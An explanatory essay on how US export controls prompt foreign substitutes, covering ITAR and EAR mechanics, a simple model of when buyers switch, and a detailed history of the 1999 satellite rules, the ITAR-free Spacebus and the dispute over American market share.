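# Export controls that spurred foreign substitutes, from ITAR-free satellites to Chinese chips

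## What counts as a foreign substitute, and why would a control create one?

An export control is a government rule that forbids the sale of certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a licence for it. Governments mostly use such rules to keep weapons, and the means of making them, from rivals. Buyers who lose access may find another seller, make the item in their own country, or redesign their own product to need less of it. The result is a foreign substitute if it does the job and the controlling government cannot cut it off.

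The textbook example is the satellites that European manufacturers began to sell without American arms-listed parts after the United States tightened its satellite rules in 1999. China's attempt since 2019 to replace foreign chips, and the machines that make them, is much larger and still unfinished. The pattern dates back at least to the eighteenth century, when Britain banned the export of machinery for making woollen, silk, cotton and linen cloth. Several prominent Americans, with Alexander Hamilton's encouragement, tried to get round the ban and build up manufacturing at home, as Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) recount in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a report for Congress. Today the United States is usually the country imposing the restrictions, and what the excluded buyers do next depends a good deal on the details of its rules.

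### How the American rules work

Two departments do most of the licensing. The State Department handles arms, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles goods with both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

The State Department controls exports of items on the US Munitions List, which has 21 categories, including spacecraft. Under its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), a seller needs approval to ship a listed item out of the country, and the foreign owner needs approval again to send it to a third country or transfer it to someone else. Exemptions exist, but the intended use "by itself, is not a factor" in whether an item is listed, so a listed part is treated as an arms export even if it is for a television satellite.

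Commerce's rules are looser and more complex. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the use and the buyer, and many goods under the EAR need none. Commerce's Entity List names foreign organisations to which sellers may ship controlled goods only with a licence. According to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Commerce added about ten Chinese companies a year to the list between 2014 and 2018, and 264 in 2024. A further rule would extend the restrictions to affiliates of listed firms, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it on hold until 10 January 2027.

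Much of the friction with allies starts when an American part goes into a foreign product. Under ITAR, the part stays controlled even inside another product, which exporters call the see-through rule. The State Department said in October 2020 that an integrated component does "not lose its identity", according to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Issues ITAR Guidance on 'See-Through Rule'* (2020). It wrote the principle into the regulations in 2022. Because exporting the product also means exporting the part, the whole product needs Washington's permission, however small the part.

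The EAR instead set a minimum-content threshold. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a foreign-made product generally stays outside American jurisdiction if controlled American content is no more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent if it is going to one of a few heavily embargoed countries. Suppose a European satellite worth $100 million contains an American valve worth $50,000. If the valve is on the Munitions List, the satellite needs American approval wherever it goes. If the valve is on Commerce's list, the manufacturer can sell the satellite to most of the world without approval, because the valve is only 0.05 percent of its value. Some goods, however, have a threshold of zero. American spacecraft parts on Commerce's list, in almost any quantity, bring the whole product under the EAR when it is going to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

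The foreign direct product rule can cover goods that contain no American parts. It applies to goods that a foreign factory makes directly from specified American technology or software. It also applies to goods from a plant where any essential equipment, including testing machines, is a product of such technology. In 2020 BIS widened the rule to cover any firm that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Since 19 November 2026 a licence requirement has also covered advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

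The amount of engineering a country needs to escape American controls therefore depends heavily on which rule it faces. Under ITAR, a manufacturer must remove every listed part but can keep its other American parts. Under the EAR's content rule, it may only have to cut the American share to 25 percent. Under the foreign direct product rule, it has to find a factory that runs without the relevant American tools, which is much harder in chipmaking.

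### Substituting, and merely waiting

Where another foreign supplier exists, buying from it is the quickest way to replace a controlled good, and Fergusson and colleagues warn that the control may then fail. Often, though, no other supplier is good enough. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined a 2007 American rule on sales to China and found that other foreign sellers did not make up for the lost American goods. The direct product rule limits this option further, because it lets Washington block sales by a Dutch or Taiwanese supplier that depends on American technology.

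Home production takes longer and costs more, but it is the hardest for the controlling state to undo. The third route is redesign, in which the buyer changes its own product so that it needs less of the restricted item or can use a less advanced version. A Chinese firm without access to the most advanced chips can combine several older ones in a single package to recover some of the performance. Real cases mix the three routes. A satellite maker that removes an American component usually redesigns the unit around it and buys the replacement from another supplier.

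Stockpiling and smuggling also keep a factory running, but they only postpone the shortage. Firms often see a control coming, since BIS takes time to write one and sometimes issues general licences that let sales continue for a while afterwards. Chinese firms may use that time to stockpile chips and equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service. China's competition regulator set terms in 2020 that oblige Nvidia, the American chip designer, to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply. Some of the Chinese firms that BIS put on the Entity List in September 2025 faced charges of smuggling controlled equipment to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker already on the list. In both cases the factory still depends on the original makers, including for the next generation of goods.

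The same is true of products that a supplier downgrades to comply with the rules. After BIS restricted two Nvidia processors in October 2022, Nvidia cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower versions to China under new names. BIS then restricted those as well. Still, stockpiles and downgraded chips give anyone developing a real substitute more time, which is what they need most.

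### When a buyer leaves and a supplier enters

It may seem odd that a buyer who can still get the better product would give it up. The reasoning fits in one line. For a single project, the buyer switches when

A < pL + C

Here A is the restricted product's advantage over the best unrestricted one, in price and performance combined. p is the chance that the controlling state will deny the sale, L is the loss if it does, and C is the cost of compliance in lawyers, paperwork and delay.

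In an invented example, the American component is worth 12 million dollars more to a satellite maker than a rival component. The chance of denial is 0.1, a denial would cost 100 million, and compliance costs 4 million. The right-hand side is 0.1 × 100 + 4 = 14 million, which exceeds 12, so the buyer switches, even though the licence would have been granted nine times in ten. With these numbers, the buyer switches whenever p is above 8 percent. The threshold is this low because a refused licence can ruin the whole project (L), a much larger loss than the small gain from a better component (A).

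Delaying a licence has an effect similar to denying it, but smaller. In a March 2026 survey of semiconductor and information technology companies, CSIS found that 56 percent faced average licence reviews of more than 180 days, and 58 percent said they had lost customers to foreign competitors. The respondents were sellers who would benefit from faster licences, so the second figure may be somewhat high. It also does not show whether those competitors had built anything new or were already in the market.

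The formula omits the one-time cost of redesign. If redesign costs 30 million dollars and the firm will build five satellites, switching to a substitute costs an extra 6 million per satellite, and the firm keeps using the controlled parts. If it will build thirty, the extra cost falls to 1 million per satellite, and the firm switches. Makers with long production runs should therefore switch first.

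Somebody also has to supply the alternative. A new supplier that spends F on development and earns a margin of m on each unit breaks even after F/m units. With 50 million dollars of development and a margin of 5 million (also invented figures), it needs ten sales. While the American product is freely available, the newcomer might expect only three, so no sensible investor would fund the project. If a control shuts the American firm out of twelve sales, the project becomes profitable. A government that covers 30 million of the development cost reduces the number of sales needed to four. Doubt about whether the control will last increases it. If the newcomer sees an even chance that Washington will lift the control before the first delivery, eliminating the protected market, it needs twenty potential sales to expect ten. This calculation leaves out interest and the risk that the product fails,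 both of which raise the number of sales needed.

Once the supplier exists, the buyer's calculation changes permanently. Suppose the supplier's growing experience shrinks the American advantage from 12 million to 1 million. Washington then repeals the rule, compliance costs vanish, and the buyer puts the chance of a new denial at only 2 percent. The expected loss from a denial is still 2 million, which exceeds the 1 million advantage, so the buyer does not come back.

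### Moving everyone at once

The two conditions can also reinforce each other. A local product is often poor partly because nobody uses it, so its maker gets no complaints from real production lines and no revenue to fix the faults. Suppose a domestic machine costs its user 12 million dollars in lost performance when it has one customer, but only 3 million when ten factories use it. If each factory would pay 5 million to be rid of the foreign risk, all ten would be better off switching together, but none will switch first. A government can urge them to switch for years without success, but a foreign control that cuts off the imported machine makes all ten switch at once.

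CSIS believes the controls helped align organisations in China that had not been fully committed to doing without American technology. This is the judgement of experienced analysts, not a measurement, but it fits the incentives.

A control also need not last to encourage substitutes, because p is a belief about the future. In 2025 the US government required licences for sales of chip design software to China, then dropped the requirement within weeks as part of a trade truce. According to CSIS, Beijing moved funding to domestic software firms while the requirement was in force, and its urgency did not fade afterwards. Chinese chip designers had learned that their supply could stop overnight for reasons unrelated to anything they had done.

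### A theory of coercion and escape

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) extend this reasoning to a model of whole countries in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. One powerful state, the hegemon, controls an input that firms everywhere want. Their main example is financial services such as payment systems. Governments first set taxes, subsidies and restrictions for their own firms. The hegemon then makes demands and threatens to cut off anyone who refuses, and production comes last.

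Let V be what a foreign firm earns with the hegemon's input and V₀ what it earns with only the home alternative. The firm will give in to any demand that costs it less than V − V₀, so that gap measures the hegemon's power. In the model the hegemon takes the whole gap, leaving the firm with V₀ whether or not it complies. A government that anticipates this can help only by raising V₀. It supports the home alternative and, because that alternative works better the more domestic firms use it, also keeps its firms away from the foreign input. In the simplest version the government bans the foreign input outright. Every country does the same, and all of them end up poorer than they would have been without the coercion.

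Clayton and colleagues treat total separation as an extreme case and find only a tendency towards it in their general model, so it is not a forecast. The model also fits export controls imperfectly. Its hegemon wants concessions and would rather keep its customers, so it can gain by binding itself to use its leverage sparingly. A state that restricts chips to keep them from a rival's army cannot make that promise without giving up the purpose of the control. The rival still has a motive to escape its dependence, but the restricting state mostly cannot reduce that motive by committing to restraint.

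A hegemon's power rises disproportionately as its control of an input approaches 100 percent, so it loses a lot of power when a substitute cuts its share from 95 to 85 percent. This follows from the standard demand model (constant elasticity of substitution) that Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) use to measure power in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*. If the elasticity, which expresses how readily users swap one source for another, is 3 (a value chosen here for illustration), then losing a supplier multiplies the cost of the input by one over the square root of the share that remains. The cost rises by a factor of about 4.5 if the lost supplier had 95 percent of the market, 2.6 if it had 85 percent, and 1.4 if it had 50 percent. A substitute with a small market share may therefore already have removed much of the threat. Clayton and his coauthors give the example of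 Russia, which developed its own payment system after the sanctions of 2014. They think this helps explain why the financial sanctions imposed after 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.

They also used language models to read company earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to the American semiconductor controls with more domestic research and development. This is evidence of effort, but it doesn't show whether the effort yields a working product or whether the firms would have made it anyway.

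### What would have been built anyway?

In the simple version of the model, the government subsidises the home alternative at the same rate whether or not a hegemon exists, because a larger home industry benefits all its users. Coercion adds only the barrier against the foreign input, so it would be wrong to attribute the subsidy to the threat.

The real cases have the same difficulty. In 2014, China published a plan for a world-leading chip industry at every stage of the supply chain by 2030. The United States did not begin to tighten its semiconductor controls until 2018. The Congressional Research Service adds that Chinese policy tends to restrict foreign firms' access to the market as local ones become capable, so some American suppliers might have lost their Chinese customers even without controls. If local firms' share of a market rises from 10 to 35 percent after a control, and would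 have reached 25 percent without it, the control accounts for only 10 points of the 25-point rise.

Accounting for what would have happened without the control can even show that the control reduced substitution. Before 2018, sales and services from American firms helped China develop some of its chip capabilities. A control that stops such help may slow the domestic industry even as it brings that industry more customers. If the local share would have reached 40 percent under open trade but is lower under the control, the control held substitution back, even if the new factories are busy.

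American officials dropped 18 products from the draft of the 2007 rule before it took effect, so Liu and colleagues could compare firms that imported those products with firms that imported the restricted ones. Most controls offer no such comparison. For those, researchers rely largely on dates, looking at which projects already had money and engineers before the control and which began only afterwards.

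## How did the 1999 US satellite rules lead to ITAR-free satellites?

From 1976 the United States generally licensed commercial satellites as arms, under ITAR. The Space Shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986 and Europe's Ariane rocket failed within months, leaving American satellite makers short of launches just as demand for communications satellites was rising fast. In 1988 the Reagan administration let them use Chinese rockets. According to Lamb (2005), in *Satellites, Security, and Scandal*, Washington offered this partly in return for China's promise to stop selling intermediate-range missiles in the Middle East.

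Congress nearly closed that route after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. It barred satellite exports to China unless the president signed a waiver in the national interest, and Presidents Bush and Clinton both signed waivers. Both also moved satellite licensing from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce took over about half of the commercial communications satellites in October 1992. The Clinton administration announced the transfer of the rest in March 1996, and the Bureau of Export Administration (1996), the Commerce office that then ran the EAR, issued the rule for that transfer on 21 October.

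### Three lost satellites

Between December 1992 and February 1996, three American-built satellites were lost when the Chinese Long March rockets carrying them failed. Each time, the satellite's manufacturer wanted the fault fixed, and helping to fix it meant advising China on rockets. The GAO, Congress's auditor, noted in 1998 that the technologies for joining a satellite to its rocket resemble those used in ballistic missiles.

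Hughes, an American manufacturer, had built the satellites lost in 1992 and 1995. After the 1995 explosion, it asked a Commerce Department licensing officer whether it could share its analysis of the rocket's nose cone with Chinese engineers. The officer agreed, mistakenly thinking the nose cone was part of the satellite. Because it is part of the rocket, only the State Department could have given permission.

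The 1996 crash did the most political damage. On 15 February, a Long March rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral, veered into a village near the Xichang launch site and killed or injured more than a hundred people. Chinese investigators blamed a bad solder joint in the guidance system. The insurers rejected this explanation and refused to cover the next launch without an independent review. A Loral executive chaired the review, which included engineers from Hughes and several European companies. In May, Loral staff faxed the preliminary report to the Chinese launch company without a licence. Chinese tests that summer confirmed one of the reviewers' proposed explanations.

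How much China gained is disputed. US government reviewers in 1998 thought the advice might have helped China find the fault sooner. They worried most that Chinese engineers had seen Western methods of diagnosis and could use them to make all their missiles more reliable. Lamb considers the gain marginal because it affected the rockets' reliability, not their range or accuracy. The State Department eventually settled with Loral for $20 million and with Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, for $32 million.

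*The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) reports that several congressional officials blamed Commerce's looser rules. That explanation fits the 1995 case fairly well, since a Commerce officer gave the wrong answer, but it fits the Intelsat 708 crash badly. Hoffner places the crash shortly after the move to Commerce, but it happened a month before the administration announced the final transfer and eight months before Commerce's rule.

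The Cox Report, commonly credited with producing the 1999 rules, also appears to have come too late to do so. Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, chaired a House committee set up in 1998 to study how China acquired American missile and nuclear technology through business partnerships, espionage and theft. Burris (2010), in *Tilting at windmills*, writes that Congress acted on the committee's recommendations. By Lamb's chronology, however, House and Senate negotiators agreed on the satellite provision on 17 September 1998 and Clinton signed it a month later, while the committee approved its report only at the end of December. Congress acted after a summer of newspaper stories and hearings, and Arms Control Today's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* traces the decision partly to their revelations about Loral and Hughes.

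The provision was one of dozens in the annual defence bill. In *Statement on Signing the Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act*, Clinton (1998) said he was "strongly opposed" to it and urged Congress to reverse it before it took effect, but Congress did not. Lamb thinks the impeachment proceedings then under way had left Clinton too weak to fight over satellites.

### What the new law did

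The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522* moved all satellites and related items on the Commerce Department's list to the Munitions List on 15 March 1999. The State Department's *Amendments to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1999) added the change to the department's rules a week later. Congress also took away the president's power to move satellites back, so undoing the change would take another law.

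Congress made a narrow exception for allies. The Act required Pentagon monitors at foreign launches of American satellites, and State Department licences for anyone helping to investigate a crash. These requirements did not apply to launches in, or by, NATO countries and other major allies. The transfer to the Munitions List had no such exception, so a French or Canadian company buying an American part now had to deal with the arms-licensing system.

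It was unclear which parts the Act covered. Its definition of related items includes fuel, ground and test equipment, replacement parts and a few other things, but does not mention components such as chips. The State Department nevertheless treated satellite components in general as munitions, according to an analysis that Lamb quotes. It also required agreements from foreign companies already operating American-made satellites in orbit. At least two American chip makers misjudged which department controlled their products.

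The change soon affected Chinese buyers. In 1998 Clinton had waived the sanctions so that Loral could deliver Chinasat 8, the most powerful commercial satellite China had ever bought abroad. In the summer of 1999 the State Department refused to let Loral export it, and the satellite was still on the ground when Lamb wrote more than five years later.

### One American valve in a French satellite

Under the see-through rule, a French satellite with even one listed American valve needed the State Department's approval wherever it went. The department applied a policy of denial to China that covered launches as well as sales, so it refused launches on Chinese rockets even when neither the satellite's builder nor its owner was American or Chinese.

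In the earlier formula, the chance of denial for a Chinese launch was 1, so a manufacturer knew it had to choose between keeping its American parts and using the Long March. The Long March was cheap. When the United States negotiated over Chinese launch prices in 1995, it insisted that they be no more than 15 percent below those of American competitors.

The rules also caused delays for customers with no interest in China. Com Dev, a Canadian supplier, typically had 10 to 12 months to deliver the filters for a satellite, and its vice president of engineering, Nigel Doran, complained in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) that waiting three months for a licence to import a connector was "just too long". He also said that the big European manufacturers had begun to write ITAR-free terms into their contracts and to penalise suppliers whose American parts affected a programme. Those terms would have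 put pressure to avoid American parts even on firms that had never thought of selling to China.

The rules also required licences for conversations. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* explains that American manufacturers needed approval to discuss technical performance with a customer, to arrange insurance (most space insurers are in London) and to talk to the ground operators who would help fly the satellite. European manufacturers had the same problem when they needed help from an American supplier. In 2007, for instance, the State Department approved a formal assistance agreement just for testing nickel-hydrogen batteries on a French satellite programme.

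### The unrestricted Spacebus

Alcatel Space, a French manufacturer, took the most advantage of this. Its standard large satellite, the Spacebus 4000, had a platform that supplied power, propulsion and steering, and a payload of radio equipment that varied with the customer. Alcatel modified the existing platform so that it contained no parts from the Munitions List, and began marketing that version in 2002.

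The company changed its name twice while it sold the product, and sources disagree on the dates. According to the most careful account, the State Department's *Blue Lantern Post-Shipment End Use Check On Satellite Components* (2008), a cable to the embassy in Paris, Alcatel Space merged with the Italian firm Alenia Spazio in 2005 to form Alcatel Alenia Space. In 2007 the French defence group Thales took a 67 percent stake, with Italy's Finmeccanica holding the rest, and the company became Thales Alenia Space. Hoffner dates Thales's arrival to 2005, but a contract announcement from December of that year still uses the Alcatel Alenia name.

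The same cable gives the best indication of which parts had to be removed. It lists American parts that the department had licensed for the Spacebus 4000 series since 2000, including propulsion valves made by Moog, helium pressure regulators, sun sensors, connectors, fuses and circuits for an onboard computer. Most important were the radiation-hardened chips and transistors, which keep working under the particle radiation that ruins ordinary electronics in orbit. None of these is a satellite's central component, but a Chinese launch was impossible until engineers had replaced every one or found a way to do without it.

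Some replacements already existed. Thales and its European rival Astrium both made the amplifier tubes that boost a satellite's signal. The European Space Agency worked with manufacturers on others that they could sell as ITAR-free, and Lamb cites small thrusters from the European group EADS as an example. By June 2005, one European component maker had told the trade press that it was dropping American parts because of ITAR.

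The agency and CNES, the French space agency, paid part of the cost of the ITAR-free Spacebus, according to Via Satellite. Neither their contribution nor the total cost of the redesign is public. Thales would not give even the State Department a parts list, so there is no full account of which suppliers replaced which parts. Doran said in 2008 that European satellites cost more than American ones and that customers were willing to pay for ITAR-free satellites.

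Apstar 6 was the first of the new satellites to fly on a Chinese rocket. It launched on 12 April 2005, six years after the American rules took effect and three years after Alcatel began marketing the design. Chinasat 9 followed in 2008, in time for the Beijing Olympics. *Alcatel wins Chinese satellite order* (2004) reports that Alcatel announced that order in June 2004, and Via Satellite's *China Buys Satellite From Alcatel* (2005) puts the contract at 100 million euros. Chinasat 6B launched in July 2007, only nineteen months after its contract was announced in December 2005. The Space Review gives 20 to 30 months as the usual gap between order and launch, so by then leaving out the listed parts was apparently not slowing production.

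Customers outside China came later. Indosat, an Indonesian operator, bought Palapa-D for a Long March launch in 2009. That February the European operator Eutelsat chose a Chinese rocket for another ITAR-free satellite, according to *China to launch Eutelsat spacecraft* (2009). Turkmenistan's government ordered one in 2011. By early 2012 the satellite maker had sold eight ITAR-free satellites and China had launched five of them, the company told Reuters (*US squeezes French-led satellite maker over China*).

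Alcatel offered one version without the listed American components but kept building others with them. Between June 2007 and January 2008 the State Department licensed 11,600 American power transistors for the Spacebus 4000 programme, most of them for future satellites with no named customer.

### How the line ended

Those purchases made the department suspicious. In May 2008 it opened a "Blue Lantern" check, its procedure for verifying whether exported arms parts went where they were licensed to go. It asked Thales Alenia Space for complete parts lists for Apstar 6, Chinasat 6B and Chinasat 9.

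The company agreed to account for the licensed parts it had bought but would not hand over the lists. Its reply, in the U.S. Embassy in Paris' *Thales Preliminary Response to Blue Lantern End Use Check* (2008), cited commercial secrecy and a 1980 French law that forbids giving technical documents to foreign authorities for use as evidence. Instead, it offered the results of an audit by an American law firm, which found some faults but thought the tracking of controlled parts was strong. But strong tracking would not catch a supplier's mistake, because the company relied on its American suppliers to certify which department controlled each item.

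The dispute went on for years. According to a 2012 SpaceNews editorial, the company said the department had broadened its questions to cover every component, whatever its origin. In December 2011 three senior House Republicans complained to the secretary of state that the department was moving too slowly. On 24 January 2012 the department told the company that it would consider denying licences to the company's American suppliers unless it received more data within 30 days.

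By a rough calculation, the State Department's threat could put far more business at risk than the ITAR-free line was worth. If Chinasat 9's price was typical, the eight satellites brought in about 800 million euros over a decade, or 80 million a year. The company's total sales in 2010 were 2 billion euros, though not all of that depended on American parts.

In 2013 the company dropped its ITAR-free line. Its officials at first blamed the State Department for trying to bring every nut and bolt of a satellite under ITAR. They changed their account on 9 August, in a company statement that SpaceNews printed in full. It said that from about 2000 several American suppliers had wrongly labelled parts on the US arms list as goods controlled by the Commerce Department. It also said the State Department had concluded that the suppliers, not the company, were responsible for any violations.

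The same day, the State Department (2013) announced a settlement with one of those suppliers, Aeroflex, an electronics maker in New York State. Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million penalty, half of which was suspended to account for its spending on compliance. The department had accused it of 158 violations. Many were unrelated to Thales, but some involved 100 chips customised for the Spacebus 4000, which Aeroflex shipped to France between 2001 and 2003 and which later flew on Chinese rockets, as SpaceNews reported. In 2014 Intersil, a Californian chip maker, agreed to pay $10 million over similar confusion about which department's rules applied. Some of its parts had also reached China.

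Hoffner concludes that the satellite had never been ITAR-free. The company's statement is weak support for this, because its suppliers might have lost their licences. The Aeroflex case is better evidence. The State Department had told Aeroflex that ITAR covered one of its satellite chips, and Aeroflex did not apply the ruling to similar products. Still, the violations look more like confusion than a scheme to arm China, because Aeroflex had relied on guidance from the Commerce Department and reported most of them itself.

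Alcatel had therefore achieved less independence than its advertising suggested. It had found European sources for some parts, but for others it had used American parts that carried the less restrictive label. The satellite was not a full foreign substitute, since Washington was able to cut it off, but only after five years of inquiry, when five of the satellites were already in orbit. It is unclear why the company did not replace the remaining American chips and continue. Perhaps Europe had no equivalent, or the business was no longer worth a dispute with the State Department.

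### The return to Commerce

By then Congress had already decided to ease controls on satellite exports to the rest of the world. The defence act for the 2013 fiscal year allowed satellites to leave the Munitions List, and the State and Commerce departments published the new rules on 13 May 2014. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Dept to License Export of Satellites* (2014) announced that most commercial, scientific and civil satellites and their parts would move to Commerce, and the change took effect that November. Although hardly anyone was still selling ITAR-free satellites, some congressional staff told Hoffner that these satellites had been the most compelling argument for reform.

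The bar on China stayed, as Congress had required. When satellites moved to Commerce in 1996, they stopped counting as arms and so escaped the arms embargo on China. In 2014 Commerce put them in a new category that the embargo still covered, however little American content a satellite contained. This closed the gap that the unrestricted Spacebus had used, because spacecraft parts under Commerce control could no longer go to China inside a European satellite. European manufacturers could now use American parts for most customers with much less trouble, but for a Chinese launch they would have to remove more of those parts than Alcatel ever did.

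Thales Alenia Space chose to keep its American suppliers. *Thales Alenia Space* (de Selding, 2026) reports that the company still spends more than $100 million a year in the United States and regards American restrictions as a risk but not a showstopper.

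## Did those rules cost American satellite makers their market?

American manufacturers' share of the world's revenue from building satellites fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 42 percent in 2002–06. Critics of the 1999 law used this decline as one of their main pieces of evidence. But the rules probably explain only a small part of the decline for companies that build whole satellites. Parts makers have a stronger case that the rules hurt them, but nobody has measured their losses well.

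### What the companies reported

Both percentages appear in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), which also contains the most detailed survey of the damage. In February 2007 the Commerce Department sent a compulsory questionnaire to 274 American space companies and business units, and 202 replied. Together they estimated that ITAR licensing had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or $588 million a year. That equaled only about 1 percent of the industry's revenue, because most of its customers were American, but Hoffner points out that it equaled about 17 percent of foreign sales.

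The State Department refused only about 1 percent of applications, and the companies mainly blamed delay. The average wait for permission to discuss a design with a foreign customer rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006.

The companies attributed less than $1 million of lost sales over the same four years to the Commerce Department's rules, although those rules covered about a fifth of the exports the companies described. This is fairly good evidence that ITAR itself did some harm, because companies merely looking for something to blame for lost contracts would probably have blamed both sets of rules.

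The total could still be too high, because a seller rarely knows for certain why a customer went elsewhere, and these sellers wanted looser rules. It could also be too low, because it leaves out customers who never asked an American company for a bid.

A CSIS working group studied the question next. *Health of the U.S. Space Industrial Base* summarises its work, and two of its co-chairs later presented the findings to Congress. Young (2009), a former Lockheed Martin executive, testified that other countries would have built up their space industries eventually, but that the controls made them do it sooner. Chao (2009) said the controls may have slowed some foreign programmes or made them more expensive, but he thought that in other cases they had pushed countries that were content with American components into making their own.

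The group's judgement doesn't add much independent evidence on the size of the loss, because it relied on the same Commerce survey. Its members also included people from Moog and Emcore, two component makers with a commercial interest in the answer. The members did agree, however, that the damage was worst among small suppliers.

Commerce repeated the exercise on a much larger scale a few years later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) drew on answers from 3,780 organisations about the years 2009 to 2012. Of the 995 that used the export control system for space products, about a third said they had lost sales. Their reported losses totalled between $988 million and $2 billion, a range because respondents chose brackets instead of giving exact figures. Most of those reporting a loss put it below $2 million over the four years, but two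 reported more than $100 million each.

Foreign space sales in the same survey rose from $4.6 billion in 2009 to $6.8 billion in 2012, according to a later presentation by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The reported losses were therefore 5 to 9 percent of foreign sales, compared with 17 percent in the earlier survey. The comparison is rough because the two groups of respondents differed a great deal, but it gives no sign that the damage was growing, even though ITAR applied throughout.

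In the 2014 survey, 223 respondents, about 6 percent of the total, said the rules had encouraged foreign organisations to offer ITAR-free products, and 257 said foreign buyers had avoided American parts or designed them out. The first figure counts American firms' opinions about their competitors, so it does not measure how many ITAR-free products existed or how many sales they won.

The Aerospace Industries Association, the industry's own trade body, estimated a far larger loss of $21 billion in satellite revenue for American manufacturers from 1999 to 2009, according to SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). More than 70 percent of the companies the association surveyed reported lost sales, according to SpaceNews.

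### Why the market shares disagree

The Air Force study alone contains three measures of the American share, and they tell rather different stories.

| What is counted | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
| The same, geostationary only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

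The often-quoted fall from 63 to 41 percent comes from the first row, with 2006 left out. Other published figures show larger falls, from 75 to 45 percent or even from 75 to 25 percent. These figures could all be right if they measure different things.

One difference is the class of satellite. In the late 1990s American companies built most of the satellites for Iridium and Globalstar, telephone networks that each needed dozens of small satellites in low orbit. A simple count of launches treats each of these as equal to a huge television satellite, so the American share was bound to drop once the networks were complete. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one spot on the equator and cost far more apiece, are a better guide to competitiveness. The American share of these fell by 10 points, about half the fall for communications satellites as a whole.

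Revenue figures have a different problem, because they include government purchases and the Pentagon buys from American companies. The American share will therefore rise in a year when the Pentagon launches several expensive satellites, even if no foreign customer has chosen an American supplier.

Some analysts count a satellite when the customer orders it, while the revenue figures count it when it is launched. If every foreign customer had left American suppliers when the rules took effect in March 1999, the American share of orders would have collapsed that year, but the American share of revenue would have held up until the satellites already under construction had been launched. Figures for short periods also exaggerate swings, because there are few large satellites in any one year.

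### How Hoffner's objections hold up

Hoffner's article is the fullest attack on the idea that American manufacturers lost their market because of the rules. It points out that the American share recovered while the rules were still in force. By 2009 the share was returning to its pre-1999 level, and in 2013 it reached 69 percent, its highest ever. Hoffner rightly complains that the 2014 Commerce report repeated the old comparison between the late 1990s and the early 2000s instead of using newer data.

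The recovery rules out the claim that ITAR permanently crippled the American industry. It is weaker evidence about exports, because the 69 percent is a share of revenue, and government satellites may account for much of the rise. The figure also comes from the same trade association data as the 63 and 42 percent. Hoffner concedes that the share might have been higher without ITAR.

The yearly figures in the Air Force study make his argument about timing stronger than he does. He notes that manufacturers book a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the order. The American share of revenue was still about 63 percent in 1999. It dropped to 52 percent in 2000 and 40 percent in 2001, then stayed between 38 and 47 percent until 2006.

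So nearly the whole fall had happened by 2001. The satellites launched that year were ordered between about 1998 and early 2000, some of them before the new rules took effect. If the rules were the main cause, the share should have kept falling after 2001, as more of the satellites launched were ones ordered under ITAR. Instead it levelled off. Some customers may have seen the change coming, since Congress passed the law in October 1998, but that could hardly explain a fall that began with the launches of 2000.

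Hoffner also argues that the good years before 1999 were largely a product of ITAR, since many satellites launched from 1996 to 1998 were ordered in the early 1990s, when, he says, ITAR applied. He is only partly right. Commerce was already licensing about half of commercial communications satellites by then, and the older version of ITAR, which still allowed for Chinese launches, was less burdensome than the one that followed.

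He also blames the collapse of the telecoms industry around 2001. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic, a planned network, cancelled its satellites. But this explanation conflicts with his point about timing. If revenue lags orders by three years, a crash in 2001 should have affected revenue in about 2004, and by then the share had already been low for three years.

A general slump doesn't explain the decline either, because world revenue from satellite manufacturing rose from $10.4 billion in 1999 to $11 billion in 2002. American revenue fell from $6.6 billion to $4.4 billion over those years, so manufacturers elsewhere must have gained what the Americans lost. The end of construction work on the big low-orbit networks by 2000 is a better explanation, because American companies had built most of those satellites. But it can't explain why American companies lost share in geostationary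 satellites.

Hoffner's claim about the number of ITAR-free sales is well supported, since Thales Alenia Space had sold only eight of the satellites by early 2012. In a written answer published with the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Impacts of U.S. Export Control Policies on Science and Technology Activities* (2009), Robert Dickman, a retired general who ran a professional society for aerospace engineers, said he believed "ITAR-free" marketing had decided the sale in six cases. American companies could not have won the Chinese orders among the eight at any price, so the rules certainly lost them that business, but it amounted to only about 1 percent of the world market.

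Hoffner's point that the satellites were never truly ITAR-free makes no difference here, because an American manufacturer had lost the order either way.

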